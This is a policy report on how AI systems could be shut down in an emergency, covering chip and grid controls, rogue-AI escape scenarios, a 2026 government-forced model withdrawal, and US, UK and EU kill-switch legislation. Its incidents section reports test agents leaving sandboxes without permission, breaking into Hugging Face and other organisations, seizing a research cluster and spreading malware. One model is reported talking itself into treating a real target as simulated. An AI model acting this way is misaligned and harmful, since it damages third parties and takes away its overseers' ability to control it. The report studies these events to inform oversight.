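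Regulators are already writing new rules for data centres to keep the grid reliable. E&E News' *AI power demand creates 'high likelihood, high impact' grid risks* reports that a NERC working group found some data centres were not sharing enough information about when they shift to backup power. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to the federal energy regulator in November. PJM has considered "ride-through" standards, which would require data centres to stay connected during a disturbance. Such standards would not create a way to cut off a dangerous site, but regulators could use the same process to find out how much backup power each site has. Officials would need to know this before they relied on cutting a site's grid connection to shut it down.

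The Brown study covers only American authorities and the sites where American frontier models run. It leaves out international coordination and controls on the model itself. It also assumes that the agent cannot quickly re-establish itself elsewhere, though Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents can. If an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order, cutting the power is unlikely to work, even if the law allows it.

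### A switch in the chip

A control inside the chip would work even if backup generators kept the power on. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would run only with a valid operating licence, according to Axios. Officials could stop a chip by withholding its next licence, but if each licence lasted a week, a shutdown could take up to a week. Licences that expired every few hours would allow a faster response, but lawful users would need new ones several times a day, and a fault in the licensing system could stop all their chips.

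Officials would also need to know which chips the dangerous system was using. If they knew only which region it was in, they would have to withhold licences from every chip there.

The think tank acknowledges that existing versions of the technology need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get round them, and that countries would have to coordinate to build the controls into all cutting-edge AI chips. Barnett and colleagues were also cautious in July 2025. They gave their lowest grade to chips that verify their own location, to chips that monitor or restrict how people use them, and to methods for checking that new chips contain such controls. The other five measures with that grade were:

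- software that monitors or restricts AI work, which they think people may subvert more easily than other controls;
- controls on consumer computers;
- AI systems that audit developers;
- models that can run only on specific hardware;
- models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses.

The forecast that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years strengthens the case for starting on chip controls early. If every new chip had a working control from today, chips without one would make up only about a tenth of the total in two years, even if none were retired. If engineers needed those two years to finish the design, ten times as many uncontrolled chips as today would be in use when the first controlled ones shipped. This is a reason to pay for research and prototypes now, but not to require a design that nobody has shown to be secure.

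### The switch as a target

A mechanism that lets officials stop thousands of chips could also be used by someone who steals access to it. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this charge in its title, and the Center for Data Innovation's warning about hackers is a milder version. Vermeer (2025) raises a related worry in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND, which considers releasing a self-replicating program to compete with a rogue AI for computing power. Ideally the program would have its own kill switch, but Vermeer treats this as optional, partly because the rogue AI might discover and use it.

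The objection is weaker for accounts and models, which companies can already turn off. A law requiring companies to maintain and rehearse these controls would create few new openings for attackers. Giving officials direct access would create more, but officials could instead send an order to the company's staff, who would check it and carry it out.

A chip-wide switch is riskier because a stolen key could stop work at many companies at once. In the invented example, a wrongful shutdown did $20 billion of harm, and the capability was worth having as long as the yearly chance of a wrongful shutdown stayed below 6%. If a chip-wide stop did $200 billion of harm, that limit would fall to 0.6%.

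Designers could divide the keys among several people or limit each key to a small group of chips. Both would make theft less damaging but would also slow a real shutdown. Requiring five people to approve an order protects against one corrupt official, but it also lets a rogue system block a shutdown by delaying or deceiving just one of the five. Designers have to decide whether the greater danger is outsiders triggering the switch or an AI preventing its use, because protecting against one can increase the other.

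### Copies out of reach

These switches work only on machines that somebody can find and control. People can run copies of an open-weight model in other countries, on private machines or under new names. Stolen weights raise the same problem, and the developer may not know copies exist.

Barnett and colleagues judge that limits on the release of open-weight models are technically ready, while stronger security for model weights would take significant effort. Both measures must be in place before the weights spread. Few people own enough hardware to run the largest models, which for a time limits where copies can go. But finding every site that could run a frontier model would be hard even with good records.

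If a rogue system has copied itself to ten sites and officials have an independent 90% chance of stopping it at each, they have about a 35% chance of stopping every copy. With 50 sites, that chance falls to about 0.5%. Stopping most of the copies would still reduce the damage, but a surviving copy might spread again.

Barnett and colleagues discuss emergency shutdown in an appendix that lists measures without grading them. In their optimistic case, a rogue system has reached only a few data centres that authorities can easily locate, perhaps through its internet addresses. In their pessimistic case, many copies run on personal computers or on a network of hijacked machines, and tracking them down might be "effectively impossible".

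The appendix therefore includes ways to slow the spread. Cloud companies, online banks and websites for hiring freelancers could check their customers' identities, which would make it harder for an AI to rent machines, hold money or recruit helpers. Companies could look for weaknesses in their own software in advance. Governments could run publicity campaigns asking people not to cooperate with a rogue AI. These measures could give officials more time, though they would not stop an agent that is already running. Like resilience spending, many of them would also help against human criminals.

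### Last resorts

Vermeer considers a rogue AI that is spreading across the world and threatens a catastrophe, a scenario that the other studies mostly don't cover. The study examines three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice, but not cutting power to individual data centres.

One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take roughly 150 detonations, and even then the walls of a data centre might protect the machines inside. The pulses could wreck the power grid that people need to survive and respond. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for using this option could be met.

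Shutting down the internet would cause less direct destruction but still do enormous harm. Industrial controls, finance and public safety depend on it, and so would the people coordinating the response. The United States would need to control network companies around the world. It might have more success shutting down the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the 12 organisations that run the system's central servers are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. A partial shutdown might slow the AI's spread, but would not remove it from machines it had already reached.

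Vermeer considers specialised AI tools relatively more likely to work. Besides the program that competes for computing power, the study describes a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the rogue AI. Its operators could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to use whatever machines it could find. But these tools are speculative. Restricting one enough to keep it under human control might leave it too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and a less restricted one might go rogue itself.

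Vermeer calls the analysis preliminary and concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide. Preventing the spread therefore matters more than preparing to reverse it.

### Which measures to install first

The cheapest measures are mostly lists and rules. A company can record every credential it gives an agent and require staff to pause the agent when they cannot explain an alert. A data centre can map its machines and keep someone on call who has permission to turn them off. Utilities can collect information about data centres' backup power, and government lawyers can draft the court application they would need in an emergency.

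Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres could also start soon. Barnett and colleagues rate espionage and the tracking of individual researchers as equally ready, but many people would find those hard to accept.

Other useful measures need a long lead time. Companies have to improve their monitoring and secure their model weights, and legislatures have to decide whether officials may cut off a data centre and under what safeguards. Chip controls probably take longest, because they need new hardware.

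However well they prepare, developers cannot recall published weights, and officials cannot catch an agent that always moves faster than they do. A single country also cannot reliably stop an AI that has spread across the world. Vermeer thinks advance agreements might help with this last problem, because governments that had planned together could each act quickly within their own borders and might not need to attempt a global shutdown.

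## Model withdrawals and escapes in 2026

In the summer of 2026, companies had to stop AI systems in practice, instead of relying on engineers' estimates of how quickly it could be done. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and in July both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems. The published accounts contain enough dates to show which steps were quick and which were slow, although none of these events was planned as a test of readiness.

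### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

By October, the June withdrawal looked like the start of a licensing system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the system "de facto" and notes that the administration has not released the framework behind it, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner had already made the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington. Conner argues there that the administration's steps together let the president decide when a frontier model reaches the public, though no single step created a licensing regime. The withdrawal showed companies what could happen if they did not cooperate.

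| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order for a voluntary scheme in which developers share frontier models with the government before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department |
| 12 June, by midnight | Anthropic disables both models for every user |
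| 26 June | Commerce allows selected partners to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 on its own services |

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says only that both models were off by midnight, which would be less than seven hours after the letter arrived.

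The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model. It did not order a shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users worldwide.

The same letter might have much less effect a second time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. A developer with such controls could obey an identical order and keep serving Americans, so the order would not help if the model itself were the danger. Even in June, the order as Anthropic described it did not bar American employees from running the models.

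### An export law used as a switch

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation requires. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers items that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously been used to justify a licence requirement for all foreigners.

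The department also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had told companies that remote access to software was not an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless found the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because a model's answers might count as controlled technology. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog replies that the letter named the models, not their answers. One Anthropic customer, a legal technology firm with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

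These doubts did not slow the shutdown, because Anthropic obeyed the order before disputing it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding and said the company was complying. A developer could have kept the models running longer by asking a court to suspend the order before obeying it. A weaker legal basis for the order would have improved the developer's chances.

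### Was the danger real?

The two sides disagree about what prompted the order. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the flaw or pull the model. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

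Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has offered less evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. When pressed on whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department was responsible for that work, according to S&P Global (2026). No other department had reviewed the order, and Kessler said none had to.

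If Anthropic is right, the June shutdown was wrongful, like the one assumed to cost $20 billion in the invented example, though it probably cost far less. There was also reason to suspect the government's motives, because the Pentagon had been trying to brand Anthropic a "supply chain risk" since earlier in the year and the defence secretary celebrated the order in public. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that nobody could easily tell a safety decision from an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. That doubt would be harmful in a real emergency, when officials need other companies to believe them within hours.

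### What customers lost

Customers could return to one of Anthropic's older models, which stayed available, or switch to a competitor. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses could have rebuilt their work around it. The episode is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a model became unavailable after a year of use, when customers would have to check that a substitute could do the same work before relying on it.

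Mythos 5 had far fewer users, but they were harder to compensate. Anthropic's partners had been using it to find and fix weaknesses in software, and they lost access for two weeks under an order meant to reduce the risk of cyberattacks. Rozenshtein pointed out at the time that the foreign employees who lost access may have included some of the researchers best placed to repair the safeguards. Commerce's letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and "certain trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press.

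Fable 5 took longer to return, and it came back with a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests. Anthropic trained the filter to block the reported technique and says it succeeds in more than 99% of cases. The filter also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and passes them to an older model. In *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, McCann (2026) warned businesses not to expect a simple return to normal. Customers who reached the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait until after 1 July.

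It is unclear what Anthropic had to prove to get the controls lifted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said government researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones already were, it is unclear why the models had to stay offline while Anthropic improved the safeguards. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to help test them and computing power for joint research. It acknowledged that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a reported flaw. Governments also lack a standard for when to lift the restrictions they impose.

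Other developers noticed the action against Anthropic. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a wider launch in July. Kessler, asked what would make the next company come forward voluntarily, answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal". The Center for American Progress article accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily, but it objects to a power that officials exercise by private letter, with no published rules.

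### The break-in at Hugging Face

Nobody ordered a shutdown in July. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which covers tests of how well its models could attack computer systems. The main cause of the incident was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal system |
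| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an internal team sees such activity in late May |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the internal system and it fails; OpenAI opens a security incident |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the system; agents get back onto the internet the same day |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
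| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flags suspicious activity, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, notifies Hugging Face and goes public |

OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. The company already had the information it needed to act sooner, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know what the other team had seen in May. They treated the problem as a damaged system. They promptly repaired it and removed the agents' stolen access, but then restarted the tests with the same models.

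Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI-assisted monitoring system that picked out the attack from ordinary traffic. Staff closed the weaknesses, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its servers when OpenAI's teams got in touch.

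The responders wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the commercial models they tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. It now advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident. This advice also applies to shutdown planning, because an order to withdraw a leading model may take it away from the people fighting an attack, as the partners who lost Mythos 5 in June had found.

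Shutting the agents out of Hugging Face did not stop them. They were also attacking OpenAI's own networks from 13 July, and by 19 July they had full control of a research cluster. Only OpenAI could end the tests, and in its account it mentions no attempt by the agents to stop it from doing so. The company later deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it.

OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on these tests. The company now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models train or take tests with tools. Besides the 30-minute rule for alerts, it is writing clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve a restart. Those clearer rules might have helped on 8 July. OpenAI also paused some training, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still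 on hold in late August.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by 24 July. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incidents dated from April, so about three months had passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything.

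Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, not by forcing their way out. They were working on exercises, run with an outside testing company, that should have been offline. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they attacked real systems as if these were part of the exercise. In one case, a model published malicious software on a website, and it ran on 15 real machines in about an hour before the site's automatic security checks removed it.

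The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected the same, then persuaded itself it was still in a simulation. A newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped without being asked, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. In any case, an emergency plan cannot depend on a model deciding to stop itself.

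The six test runs involved were among 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but companies run a very large number of these tests, and a person reading a small sample would almost certainly miss all six. Anthropic has since installed a filter that blocks suspected escape attempts in real time, ends the task and alerts a human. The company also asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before each test and to monitor the models continuously. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that its earlier security work had overlooked tests, "and third-party evaluations above all".

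When Commerce's June order made Anthropic withdraw its models, at least one Claude model had already attacked a real organisation, and nobody in the government or the company knew. Officials were worried about what customers might do with the models, but the unauthorised attacks came from tests, which a ban on foreign users was not designed to stop.

### How much the escapes change

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss of control possible. People who think the period of low danger is over can point out that OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries, found new weaknesses in well-defended systems and kept going for weeks. There may also be other incidents that nobody has found, since Anthropic discovered its own only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check. Anthropic's explanation has also become less reassuring. In July it considered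 its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by the end of August it also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Members of Congress responded to the disclosures with the kill-switch bills.

The opposite reading is that ordinary incident response was enough. Hugging Face contained the intrusion with standard security work, OpenAI ended its tests, and nobody needed a court order or a power cut. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test, and the companies had loosened the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding the public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in such a test. The Hugging Face incident looks more like a deviation than a bounded loss of control on the three-degree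 scale of Stix and colleagues.

That reading is right about the harm, but it relies on favourable conditions. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI-assisted defences, and the organisations that Anthropic's models attacked were much worse at noticing the attacks. The agents depended on computers belonging to a company that wanted to stop them. OpenAI expects many other models to reach similar abilities soon, including some that anyone can download, and an agent built on a downloadable model might run on machines that nobody has identified. Neither the June withdrawal nor the July escapes tested a shutdown in which the machines were unidentified or the developer refused to cooperate.

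The law firm Lowenstein Sandler took a middle position, arguing that two disclosures in nine days do not make an industry pattern but that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Officials who wait before building the means to shut down AI systems can learn from near misses like these, though these incidents are better evidence of how often models exceed their limits than of the chance of a catastrophe. The escapes also show how much warning time an organisation can lose before it understands the warning. OpenAI's staff saw the first clear sign in late May, but the company did not begin stopping the tests until 19 July, and a government would probably hear later still.

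## Legal powers to order a shutdown

When the Commerce Department stopped two Anthropic models in June, it relied on export law because Congress had passed no law on shutting down AI. Legislators in Washington and London drafted such laws during 2026. In the US House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to keep the means to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a clause for the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down both AI systems and the data centres that run them (NC12, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, Sobel 2026). The European Union already has a limited law of this kind in Article 93 of its AI Act, which lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose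 models.

| | US House bill | Sobel's clause (UK) | Article 93 (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Introduced on 23 July 2026 | Government opposes it | In force |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Secretary of State | European Commission |
| Trigger | A "covered incident" has occurred | An AI system has helped to compromise a network, with a risk of catastrophe | The Commission considers it "necessary and appropriate" |
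| Built beforehand | Means to stop or suspend a system | Shutdown equipment and secure channels | Nothing specific to shutdown |
| Drills | None | Regular exercises | None |
| Review | Petition within 48 hours; federal appeals court within 60 days | Report to Parliament within seven days; High Court for enforcement action | EU courts |
| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | A criminal offence, penalty unspecified | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

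Other American proposals have got no further. Rand Paul blocked the Senate's bill, S.5417, in September, and Representative Kean has sponsored another. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. California issued official recommendations on 18 November, but they are not binding unless legislators enact them.

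### Which companies the American bill covers

The House bill applies to an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others, for example as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill would therefore exempt a laboratory that spent a billion dollars on training but sold nothing, however dangerous its model, and a developer that published its model weights and earned little from them.

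The computing power allowed under the $100 million threshold also depends on cloud prices. If they halve, a developer can use twice as much before the law applies. To keep the law current, the Secretary would have to revise its definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account what the systems can do and how developers release their weights. This sensibly addresses the worry that rules written around one training method will become obsolete, but it also means that the Secretary, not Congress, would decide much of the law's reach.

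Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down completely. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving the operations that depend on it to an earlier version. That last measure would matter to a hospital or power company, which might have no substitute ready.

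The Secretary would have to issue the rule requiring a shutdown capability within 90 days, but would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for how to shut a system down. Companies might therefore have to build their controls before the government had published the standards.

The bill also requires no drills by companies or officials, so it covers the technical controls and the legal authority but not the practised staff. The Secretary could investigate a company and fine it up to $2 million a day for lacking the required controls, but without a test nobody may notice that they are missing or broken. The bill also weakens the incentive to check, because a violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose switch failed during an emergency could try to use this defence. A drill every few months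 would find many such defects earlier, and Congress could add this requirement to the bill at little cost.

### When the Secretary could act

Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes a power over any AI system that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill itself is narrower. The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a covered incident had already occurred, and there are four kinds:

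- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with it;
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

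Only the deaths-or-damage test requires any harm. The Secretary could act without waiting for ten deaths if a model had hidden something from its monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights, but could not act on strong evidence that an incident was about to happen. The gentler measures are meant to apply when there is a "credible risk" of an incident. Companies might have to be ready to slow a system at that point, but the Secretary could not yet order them to.

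The government might also hear about an incident too late, because a company would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. OpenAI began stopping its tests about a week after the break-in at Hugging Face, so a company that used its full 15 days could have reported a similar break-in after it was over.

The bill might not have applied in July. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The exclusion is sensible because companies deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour in tests and should not risk a shutdown order for finding it. The government could argue that the agents left the test when they attacked another company, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill sets no such limit on "other structured testing". A short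 amendment would settle this by excluding only what stays inside the test environment.

The drafting dates may explain the gap. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI went public, and Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) makes the July escapes the main argument for it. But the printed text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so the sponsors wrote their definitions before they could have known about it.

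### Appeals, fines and companies that cannot obey

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and not answering would count as a refusal, so the company might wait a week for a decision. It would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Making companies obey while they appeal makes sense in an emergency, because a company that could keep a dangerous model running during an appeal would have a strong reason to appeal every time. But if an order was a mistake, customers would lose the model until the mistake was corrected.

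A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. For a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, that is about two weeks' revenue for each day of defiance. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $137 million a day and might treat the same fine as an ordinary business expense. The European rule would allow a fine of up to $1.5 billion against the larger company, which the American fine would take 75 days to reach at its maximum rate. The Secretary would have to hold a hearing before imposing a fine, so in the first hours the threat of a court order would probably matter more. The bill allows the Attorney General to seek a court order even before a violation has occurred.

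These penalties can work only if the company is able to obey. The Washington Examiner article against the bill opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. In that case the government would need help from the data centre, its network providers or its electricity supplier, and the bill gives the Secretary no specific power over any of them. The bill would also leave in place the legal obstacles that the Brown study found to cutting off the electricity.

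### Sobel's clause

Sobel's clause covers data centres. Their operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, give ministers secure communication channels and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, an operator could not resume work until it had reported on the incident and taken steps to prevent another. If a minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking these rules, officials could close the premises and turn off the systems.

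A minister could use the power only if an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of an important network, and the compromise carried a reasonable likelihood of disaster, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human life. The minister could act before the disaster happened, but the clause would not cover an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon without compromising a network.

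Parliament would also have to do more than pass the clause, because under it regulations "may" give the minister these powers, and a government could leave them unused for years. The clause makes it an offence to fail to meet the requirements on equipment, channels, exercises and recovery, but an operator that met them all and then refused to shut down would not clearly commit an offence unless the regulations made refusal one. The clause also guarantees a route to the High Court when officials use their enforcement powers, but it has no provision for challenging the original order, so an operator would have to rely on ordinary judicial review.

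Eleven other MPs sponsored the clause, among them Conservatives, a Plaid Cymru member and an independent. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records the Commons debate of 16 June, in which Sobel pointed out that Greater London is Europe's largest data-centre market and that the government can regulate the buildings because they are in Britain. This is the best practical argument for a British power, because the government could order the shutdown of a London data centre without relying on the cooperation of a company in California.

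In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and two other peers proposed a revised version. According to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), it would extend the duties to companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale and set a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Sobel's clause applies only to AI available to many people in Britain or to essential services, so it would not cover an escape by an unreleased model. The Lords version also includes emergencies caused by any AI system operating from a data centre, so a minister could respond to an unreleased model by shutting down the data centre, but not by ordering the developer to stop the model.

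Clement-Jones separately proposed letting the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, set safety standards and require a company to suspend a model that failed them. The institute could act before any incident, once a model's abilities posed a material risk to essential networks. This earlier trigger would suit a danger that develops slowly, but the institute would have to defend its forecast of what a model might do.

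### Why the British government refused

The government rejected the last-resort power on 11 September. The Cabinet Office justified the decision by saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) cites a BBC report for the government's reasoning that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available, or if somebody developed it, in another country.

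But the government was already seeking a power that could have part of the same effect. In August it proposed letting ministers, on national security grounds, order companies in critical sectors to stop using, disable or remove a particular supplier's products or services. If a minister considered an AI model a national security risk, they could order hospitals and power companies to disconnect it. The order would go to the model's customers, so it would protect British services but wouldn't stop the model itself.

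This power has weaker safeguards than the one the government rejected. Martin (2026) explains in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the power adapts the law Britain used to restrict Huawei equipment in its mobile networks but drops some of that law's transparency requirements. Ministers would have to name the company that received an order but not the banned supplier, and they would have no duty to send the supplier a copy. They could also forbid the company to discuss the order. Sobel's clause would require a public report within seven days and oblige the minister to seek a debate in both Houses.

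The government had not ruled out other AI laws either. Three days before the rejection, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligence but was "exploring" narrower measures. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Britain had to prepare for AI agents that act beyond their instructions and could not rely solely on the companies to manage the risk. He promised a specialist team for major incidents and said the government would consider using the cyber bill to protect essential services (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

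An amendment followed a week later. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment's purpose is to understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and that detailed rules will follow consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) is more critical, and describes a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and penalise those that refuse. If an energy company relied on a model, the model's developer could become a "critical supplier" subject to the law. Smith complains that the government introduced these powers at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving peers and MPs perhaps one day to examine them.

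The amendment had not become law by late November. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, and the bill was still going through Parliament on 28 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even if the amendment becomes law as Smith describes it, it would do more to help the government find out about dangerous systems than to help stop them. That could still help with a later shutdown, because officials cannot order one for a danger they have not noticed.

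### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Article 93 is the only one of these powers that officials can already use against a general-purpose model. It lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its legal duties, reduce a risk, restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk to the EU. A provider that refuses a request can be fined. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

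The article seems better suited to a dispute that lasts weeks than to an emergency that lasts hours. Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can then make the provider's promises binding. The article sets no deadline for a shutdown and requires no special equipment or drills. A company willing to cooperate would probably have stopped the model before the dialogue finished, and a fine for an unwilling one might come too late.

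The Commission's power is also limited to the European market, so a model it removes there can go on running in California or Singapore. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. OpenAI's research model, the source of the danger in July, was never meant for sale. It would therefore have been difficult to reach under this article, as it would have been under Sobel's original clause and perhaps under the American bill. Drafters in all three jurisdictions had expected the danger to come from products on sale.

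### Is a national power futile?

Some people who are deeply worried about AI support the British government's objection. According to a Slovenian report, Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about AI's dangers, found the government's decision understandable. He reasoned that one country could not operate a switch without the cooperation of AI providers and infrastructure operators. Hale's headline uses a blunter quotation, that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

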